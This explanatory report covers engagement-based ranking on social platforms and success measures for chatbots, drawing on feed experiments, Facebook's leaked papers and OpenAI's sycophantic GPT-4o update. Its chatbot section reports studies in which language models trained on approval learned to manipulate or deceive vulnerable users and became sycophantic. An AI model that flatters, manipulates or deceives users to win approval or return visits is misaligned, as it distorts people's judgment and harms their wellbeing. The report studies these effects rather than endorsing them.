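- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
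- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations about Democrats or Republicans.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both sides to value.
- *Add News* inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views.

Across all five, an index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the range past about one in every hundred people. The thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has widened every two and a half years. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, and not everyone would count the second change as an improvement.

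Participants spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers don't know why X was different. Participants reported slightly worse experiences of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Well-being, empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change measurably. News knowledge didn't either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

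These results are compatible with the null results from Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations, and the effect found by Stray and colleagues is less than a quarter of that size. That effect could still be a fluke, because Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and at the threshold they used for polarization, about one test in twenty will look significant by luck. But the estimates for all five rankings pointed the same way, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar change with a different ranking. The real effect may also be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people mostly use social media on their phones.

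The five rankings also show that a social goal can conflict with what users enjoy. *Add News* had the largest estimated reduction in polarization (0.044 standard deviations), but it also worsened people's experiences by 0.068. A company that judged feeds by user satisfaction would probably have dropped it. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization by almost as much without significantly worsening people's experiences, so the conflict may depend on the ranking's design. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges that the team never really tested the rankings on users beforehand, which a company would have done.

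An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller platform that lets outsiders build feeds, suggests that a less hostile feed can also be more pleasant. William Brady and colleagues gave each of 2,000 users one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 per cent more afterwards. The third feed reduced the influence of people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

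Brady's third feed mostly made a few loud users less prominent, whereas *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* showed people unfamiliar material. That could explain why users liked Brady's feed but not the other two, though Bluesky's users lean left and may differ in other ways.

Users of the engagement feed on Bluesky thought their network was more hostile to the other party than users of the other feeds did, but they didn't post, like or share differently. They also underestimated how much others tolerated toxic posts. Brady suggests in Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) that they had watched toxic posts start fights and concluded that people disapproved. Earlier results from a simulated platform were more worrying. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants, in which engagement ranking made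 people overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. This overestimate was linked to a greater intention to post such content themselves. People may behave differently when the audience is real, so the Bluesky result probably deserves more weight.

### Does a platform have to rank by engagement?

A company may never launch a feed that users enjoy more if it would cost the company money. The best public evidence on this comes from a workshop where academics and staff from seven platforms shared what they knew. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) later collected published and leaked results relevant to what the group had agreed.

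They found strong evidence that ranking by engagement brings people back. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent less time there and returned less often. In the 2020 Meta experiment, the chronological feed reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. In a long-running Twitter test, people with the chronological feed saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than other users.

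These comparisons set a full ranking system against almost no ranking. The full systems included measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so the results cannot show that ranking by engagement alone would have done best. Cunningham and colleagues report that adding signals of quality often increases retention further. Facebook removed many of these signals, such as penalties for clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years it was less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it moved tabloid-style videos down its rankings. Viewing time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and then passed that of a comparison group.

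Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, which can be too short to show its long-term effect. Suppose a new quality signal lowers activity by 0.5 per cent at first, and the effect then improves by 0.1 percentage points a month. Activity is back to normal after five months, the company has made up its earlier losses after ten, and after two years activity is 1.9 per cent above normal. A two-week test would show only the initial loss, so the company would reject a change that was good for its business.

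Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, tells Hendrix that persuading colleagues to accept worse numbers now for better ones in two years is hard when "nobody knows what actually will be good in two years." A company could therefore keep an engagement feed even if it would earn more from a different feed. This comes close to third-degree path dependence, in which somebody could have found out that another path was better. A longer test costs money and delays other changes, but Facebook and YouTube show that large platforms can afford one.

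Platforms can also ask people about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few users see these surveys, so companies train models to predict what everyone else would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between the predictions and real answers, so the predictions accounted for only around 4 per cent of the variation. Clicks are far more plentiful than survey answers, which may be one reason engagement still dominates.

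Other people with long industry experience argue in Lawfare that companies already consider much more than engagement, because they want their platforms to last. The evidence on quality signals partly supports this argument, but the workshop's organisers believed in these signals from the start, and companies choose which of their successes to publish.

When a platform adds a quality signal because it raises retention, the platform still measures success by retention. Users benefit from seeing less clickbait, but they see less only where that brings them back. Improving the same system would not advance a goal that never affects return visits, such as political knowledge. The 19 extra seconds a day on X are encouraging because they suggest that at least one platform could have pursued a social goal without losing desktop users' time, even if that time had been its only measure of success.

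### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that don't

Researchers experiment on chatbots by changing their manner, instructions or training, because a chatbot has no queue of posts to reorder. Chai's live tests, in which the app chose replies likely to keep people talking, are the closest equivalent to a feed experiment. Those tests measured how much people used the app, and other researchers have since studied how chatbots affect their users.

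*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. The researchers divided them into nine groups by the version of ChatGPT they used (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the kind of conversation they had with it (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Participants had to use the chatbot every day and averaged about five minutes a day.

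The assigned differences had small and mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones left people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, and this result attracted the most attention. But they chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off without one.

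Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, controlled a chatbot's manner more finely by adjusting activity inside a language model to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. In trials with 3,532 people, a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot was the most appealing, while stronger versions put people off. Over a month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet showed more signs of attachment and became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health did not noticeably improve. This growing wish to return despite fading enjoyment resembles the gap between the impulsive and reflective sides in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, and a company that measured only return visits would have counted it as a success.

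*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly what happens when a chatbot is sycophantic. The study first compared eleven models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. It then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that could disagree with them.

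People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were about 13 per cent more willing to use it again. The researchers measured intentions after a single conversation, so some of these people may have tried to repair the relationship later anyway.

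Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found something similar for politics in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and thought it was unbiased, but considered the challenging one highly biased. A company that relied on users to report bias would therefore have missed the problem, and might have made its chatbot more agreeable in response.

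These experiments compare finished chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined how training on approval might produce such a chatbot. They trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking a trip. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised their scores. Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

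This makes the behaviour hard to catch. A reviewer who read fifty random conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The experiment shows what training on user approval can do rather than what commercial chatbots usually learn, because real people are less predictable than simulated ones and companies rarely train on approval alone. The milder problem has occurred outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to its GPT-4o model.

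Some of the damage can happen without any bad intention towards users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic*, retrained five models to sound warmer. Their error rates on factual and medical questions and similar tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The retrained models were also more likely to accept a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. A company might choose warmth as a goal because it cares about lonely users, and it would still need to measure accuracy separately to notice the increase in errors.

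The chatbot experiments found larger effects than most of the feed experiments, but their effects were also easier to detect. Cheng and colleagues asked people about a conflict immediately after a conversation about it, while Stray and colleagues asked about political parties after months in which people had also watched television and talked to their families. There is also less commercial evidence on chatbots. Users were more willing to return to an agreeable chatbot, which suggests that a company would lose something at first by making its chatbot less agreeable. It is not known whether users would come to value the franker version after a year, as YouTube's viewers seem to have accepted fewer tabloid videos, and a month-long trial is too short to find out.

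### After the ranking changes back

Most of these experiments compare two objectives side by side. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested whether the order of the feeds matters. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 X users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some of them had been using the other feed, so the researchers could observe the effects of switching in each direction.

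Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people more active and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on opinions. About three times as many participants had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so a lack of data doesn't explain this.

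The likely explanation is that the algorithm introduced people to accounts they then chose to follow, particularly those of conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these posts kept appearing after the algorithm was switched off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those the researchers switched to the algorithm ended up with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who were not switched. Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves are also easier to influence in some way the survey missed.

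This is good evidence of path dependence but not of lock-in, because anyone can easily unfollow an account, and people who like the accounts they found have no reason to. It also complicates the other experiments. When Guess and colleagues switched Facebook's algorithm off, much of its influence may have remained through the pages and groups that people had already joined. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their chronological baseline. If a platform abandons engagement ranking, its old objective could continue to shape what people see.

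Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also leaves everyone else's posts unchanged. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, politicians and publishers might write differently. Iyer recalls publishers telling Meta that its incentives had led them to publish things they weren't proud of. Such changes could make a new ranking far more effective than any trial suggests, but politicians and publishers could also learn to exploit it, as they did the old one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone on a platform had a chronological feed. Retweets fell by 1.5 per user on average, but engagement rose in about a third of the simulated cases.

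Stray and colleagues' trial ran for six months, which is long for an experiment. They point to industry experience that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months, which suggests that the trial was long enough to capture most of the direct effect. But friendships, political loyalties and a teenager's expectations of what a conversation is like may take years to change. A company could follow people for that long, as Facebook did when it studied the removal of quality signals. An outside researcher with a browser extension loses participants every month, and only 3,739 people answered Stray and colleagues' final survey.

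Lock-in concerns the company more than the user, and no experiment has randomly assigned companies to different success measures. Facebook and Twitter each kept some users on a different ranking from everyone else for years, which suggests that the software was not a major obstacle to using another objective. But those tests covered small groups and didn't require the companies to give up advertising income from other users or change the targets by which they judged their staff.

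## Company records: Facebook's measure of meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed the target for all its product teams at once. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told them to stop concentrating on relevant content and start "helping you have more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Outsiders can follow what happened next because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress a large collection of internal notes in 2021, and journalists obtained redacted copies.

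### From well-being to points

Zuckerberg justified the change by its effect on well-being. Research suggested that talking with friends was better for people than passively watching videos. He said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, promised that it would show more posts from friends and family, more posts that started conversations, and fewer posts from publishers and businesses.

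The company also had a less publicised commercial reason. Hagey and Horwitz, in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. Data scientists never worked out why, though they suspected that professional video contributed. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

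The team had little more than a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded than how, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The team also used experiments that had given some people's posts a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts those people would write. The points for "meaningful" interaction therefore depended partly on what kept people posting, and the company wanted to reverse a decline in posting.

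These were the weights for the first half of 2018:

- a like: 1 point
- a reaction emoji (love, haha, wow, sad or angry), or a reshare without any text: 5 points
- a reply to an event invitation: 15 points (Hagey and Horwitz give 30)
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30 points

A comment of about five words was long enough to count as significant, which earned 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger was worth 30 × 0.3 = 9 points.

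The feed had to rank posts before anyone had responded to them, so it used predictions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, reconstructed the formula in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For each post, the system estimated the probability that a user would like it, comment on it and so on, multiplied each probability by the points for that action, and added the results. Leaving closeness aside, a 2 per cent chance of a long comment was worth 0.6 points and a 50 per cent chance of a like was worth 0.5, so the first post could rank higher even if the comment was an argument against it.

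### Complaints from publishers, parties and staff

At first the measure did what the business needed. In tests in August 2018, comments fell more slowly than before, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Content from close friends was more trustworthy, and users found it more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

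That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook executive to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and articles about animals struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same pattern appeared in a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, because a provocative story can attract both.

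Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. The parties are anonymous and the figures are their own. Parties that run negative campaigns would probably also prefer to blame Facebook rather than their own strategists, but their account is consistent with the incentives that the points created.

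### Which fixes Facebook made

The best-documented revisions are to the weight of the angry reaction, which *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces through the papers. Suppose one post gets 100 likes and another gets 10 likes and 20 angry reactions.

| Date | Points per angry reaction | Score of post with 100 likes | Score of post with 10 likes and 20 angry reactions |
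|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 100 | 110 |
| 2018 | 4 | 100 | 90 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 100 | 40 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to reduce the value of several emoji reactions to that of a like or to zero. One employee thought this would be easier than identifying toxic comments. At the last minute, managers dropped a plan to apply the change worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution" had won because the company did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. This concern was reasonable, since another employee had pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

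When Facebook cut the weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they used Facebook as much as before. According to Metz, staff had also considered half a point, and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

Facebook also cut the weight of a reshare from 30 points to 1.5 in 2020, but kept the weight of comments high. Merrill and Oremus found that until that autumn even a one-character comment counted for 15 points. If ordinary comments were still worth that much afterwards, the angry post in the table would need only ten of them to score 160, even with its angry reactions worth nothing. Narayanan thinks the 2020 changes may have backfired by favouring posts that provoke comments, though he has no later documents to confirm this.

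Executives resisted a broader change to what staff called the "downstream" part of the formula, which moved a post up if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook did so in the spring of 2020. That April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues that he was willing to test it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, or meaningful social interactions, was the number Facebook had introduced two years earlier to stand in for users' well-being. Zuckerberg would not accept a material drop in it, even for a change that his own staff thought would make the feed healthier.

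In August 2021, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects like politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

### Facebook's defence

A spokeswoman told Metz that the 2018 measure was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that it drew on a significant amount of internal and external research, and that Facebook had run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the measure at different strengths. Backstrom believed that people will exploit any optimisation, which is why the company employs a team to limit the damage. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*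 quotes a statement in which Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

Facebook is right about the history of the divisions, but its staff had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded outrage, which could be true however old the divisions are. The randomised feed studies of 2020 support Facebook better. They found that removing reshared posts did not measurably change political attitudes, though by then the company had already cut the weight of reshares.

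The tests before launch were probably less informative than they sound. They could show how users responded to a different feed, but not how political parties would adapt to it, because a Polish party had no reason to rewrite its posts while only a small sample of users saw the new feed. The research on well-being concerned contact with friends and family, but the formula also gave points, though fewer, to strangers arguing under a news story.

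### How much the leaked papers can prove

The papers are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff knew and when, because staff wrote the notes for one another and not for the public. The papers are weaker evidence of why executives decided as they did. Zuckerberg's condition about MSI, for instance, comes from Stepanov's account of a meeting. The evidence of how the formula affected Polish or Spanish politics is mostly the political parties' own testimony, with no comparison group.

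Haugen was worried about harm, so the files she copied may contain more warnings than a random sample of Facebook's records would. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin say in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the files give a fragmented picture. When they published a series of internal notes explaining the measure, they left out two parts that contained sensitive information. They also describe a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking made people use Facebook more but devalued friendship, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. A presentation like that records one employee's opinion, not a finding by the company.

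Reporters have also read the same papers differently. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell after the change, as Facebook had predicted. Metz, citing a 2019 research note, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose. Both could be true if people spent less time in other parts of the app.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the headline on Merrill and Oremus's article implied Facebook had singled out anger, when all five emoji started at 5 points. The objection is fair, and other figures in the article support it. In 2020 people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. Even at 5 points each, the angry clicks would have come to about 2 billion points, compared with 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. The weight on anger could decide how far an inflammatory post spread, but it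 can't have dominated most people's feeds.

### Did the aim change too?

The individual weights were not locked in. Staff proposed a lower value for anger in July 2019, and when Facebook later adopted one, it lost no measurable activity. The delay of more than a year looks more like an avoidable mistake, the kind Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree, because Facebook could have learned this sooner by testing the change.

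The stated aim changed as well. Stepanov (2021) reported in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that 57 per cent of the posts Americans saw in their feeds still came from friends and family, in line with Facebook's earlier changes. A year later, Facebook renamed the main feed "Home" and described it as a place to "discover new content", according to Fortune (2022). A separate tab showed posts from the friends, groups and pages a user followed, newest first.

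By the second quarter of 2026, friends' posts accounted for 20.2 per cent of views in Facebook's American feed, according to the *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Recommended posts from strangers, together with a small miscellaneous category, made up 50.4 per cent, up from 9.5 per cent in 2021 (Zuckerman, *What content is popular on Facebook?*, 2021). The report's companion guide warns that comparisons over time may be imperfect, but a change in counting is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

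In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., similarly found that Americans spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook viewing content from friends. Meta supplied that figure and had a reason to emphasise it, because the government was accusing the company of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends. The judge attributed the shift away from friends' content to several causes outside Meta's control, such as people moving their conversations into group chats and faster mobile data making it easy to watch video anywhere.

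Changing course was expensive. Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* quotes the judge's estimate that Meta spent around $4 billion in one year on Reels, its short videos. If Meta had been locked in to the 2018 framing, it would have found that too expensive.

Under both framings, Facebook kept tracking how often people came back, and it diluted its goal of meaningful interaction where pursuing that goal didn't bring them back. In April 2018, three months after the announcement, staff found that the new measure was reducing the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They compensated by recommending more video, and by the end of September they were mixing the measure with video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that the measure was no longer effective for "growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better strategy.

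Meta still uses the phrase in its public account of how it ranks posts from friends, groups and pages. It lists more than 100 prediction models, and one of those it uses most predicts how likely a person is to "meaningfully interact" with a post. The definition now includes time spent viewing the post, which is close to the passive consumption that Zuckerberg wanted to reduce in 2018. Predicted answers to user surveys also count. For posts from strangers, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes predictions of how long someone will look at a post and whether they will share or like it. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that users can now add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot.

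Meta has also returned to advertising time spent as a success. In July 2025 it said Americans were spending over 20 per cent more time watching videos on Facebook than a year earlier, and it wanted the number to keep rising, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

The records don't establish that Facebook's attachment to engagement was lock-in. Facebook and Instagram earned nearly all of their $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, so the company had a strong financial reason to prefer a measure that tracked attention. Lock-in would require that executives wanted a different measure but found it too difficult to adopt. In the disputes that Hagey and Horwitz describe, people argued about how much engagement to give up for a particular fix, and nobody seems to have proposed that Facebook stop measuring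 its success by engagement.

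## Company records: ChatGPT's success measures and the decision to sell advertising

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a hastily assembled research demonstration. By the autumn of 2025 the company had a target for daily users, and in February 2026 it began showing advertisements to some users. Outsiders have no record of OpenAI as complete as the notes Haugen copied at Facebook. However, for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. OpenAI's published explanations contain more technical detail but less about who disagreed.

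### From impressive demonstrations to daily users

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers judged a release mainly by whether it impressed people, as the image generator DALL-E had. Nick Turley, who joined in the summer of 2022 to help develop commercial products, wanted numerical measures. In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that the tracking was controversial and that colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 the rate at which users came back each day or week had become an important measure.

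OpenAI's product team replaced the company's first measure of success within months, although some researchers preferred the original. Turley's account gives no sign that the change was difficult or expensive.

OpenAI's staff had already argued about chatbots that keep people coming back. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using the company's language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."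 If she is right, OpenAI can't fully excuse that harm by citing Collingridge's dilemma, in which nobody can see the need for change while change is still easy.

### The update that flattered people

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI's engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. They picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety and tested each one with a small group of users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

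HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. A member of the team said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the launch on Friday 25 April. Users complained straight away. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and got the reply that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday engineers changed the model's standing instructions to tone it down, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

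OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training went wrong. The company's reward signals measure, among other things, whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

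OpenAI did not say what the primary signal measures or how much each signal counts, but an example with invented numbers can show how the weakening might work. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on users' ratings.

| Share of the score from user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
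|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank answer until ratings make up a third of the score, and flattery beyond that. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them in one update. If two new signals each made up 20 per cent of the score and favoured flattery this strongly, each would look harmless in its own test, but together they would make training favour flattery. In OpenAI's early assessment, its changes to feedback, memory and fresh data had similarly each looked beneficial, but may have made the model more flattering when combined.

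The tests before launch were poorly suited to catching this because they partly used the same proxy, user approval. OpenAI compares versions by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which answers users prefer side by side, and by usage. Using these measures to test a model trained to earn approval is much like testing a crime model against more arrest records. OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, although its written guidelines already discouraged the behaviour and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

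The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some found the model slightly off. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, managers overruled a specific objection, which is worse than ignoring a vague one. OpenAI accepts that it launched HH because test users liked it, and that this was the wrong decision.

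The reversal was also less complete than it looked, because OpenAI went back to GG, a late-March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. Each update bundles many changes, so the company could not simply remove the flattery and keep the rest.

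Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how many of these crises a franker model would have prevented.

### The measure that stayed

After the HH episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. In August 2025 it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness. It also began prompting people to take breaks during long sessions, and said that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked.

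But OpenAI kept tracking whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to something useful. HH fits this reasoning poorly, since people came back to it more often and OpenAI still had to withdraw it.

That same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users hated it, saying that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. For these users, GPT-5 was not an easy substitute for GPT-4o, even though it came from the same company at the same price.

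They were probably a small minority. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. But with 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. An attached memo set goals, including raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Around the same time, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendly again for those who wanted it. Users can now choose a personality, such as "candid" or "quirky". On 2 December the company declared a "code red", which PPC Land describes as directing all its resources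 towards improving the product.

A company can meet a target for daily users without building a chatbot that flatters people, since faster or more accurate answers would also bring them back. A company that is losing users to rivals also can't ignore the loss. But OpenAI's reforms after HH covered its training and launch checks, and six months later its staff were working towards a daily-user target that HH would have helped them reach.

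### Why OpenAI turned to advertising

Altman called advertising a last resort in 2024, according to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in an article on Advisor Perspectives. She estimates that OpenAI burned through about $8 billion in 2025. Its revenue that year was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, but it expected to spend $115 billion on data centres and other capital projects by 2029. On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would test advertisements in the United States. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for them in its Gemini chatbot (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's advertisements would appear to adults on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

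OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

- Advertising should support the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they carry clear labels.
- Advertisers cannot see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation or pay for a version without advertisements.
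- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

The last principle covers only time spent, which OpenAI had already rejected as a measure in August 2025. Return visits, the measure OpenAI said it did watch, do not appear in the principles.

Olson thinks even the narrow pledge will be hard to keep and harder to check. Managers could make ChatGPT slightly more charming and defend the change as user-friendly, and outside researchers would struggle to detect it. She notes that Meta reported an 8 per cent rise in engagement in the second quarter of 2025 and a 22 per cent rise in advertising revenue. That comparison overstates the effect of engagement, because advertising prices and targeting also affect revenue. She also cites a report that about a fifth of OpenAI's employees used to work at Meta, which shows that OpenAI has the expertise but not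 that it intends to use it as Meta does.

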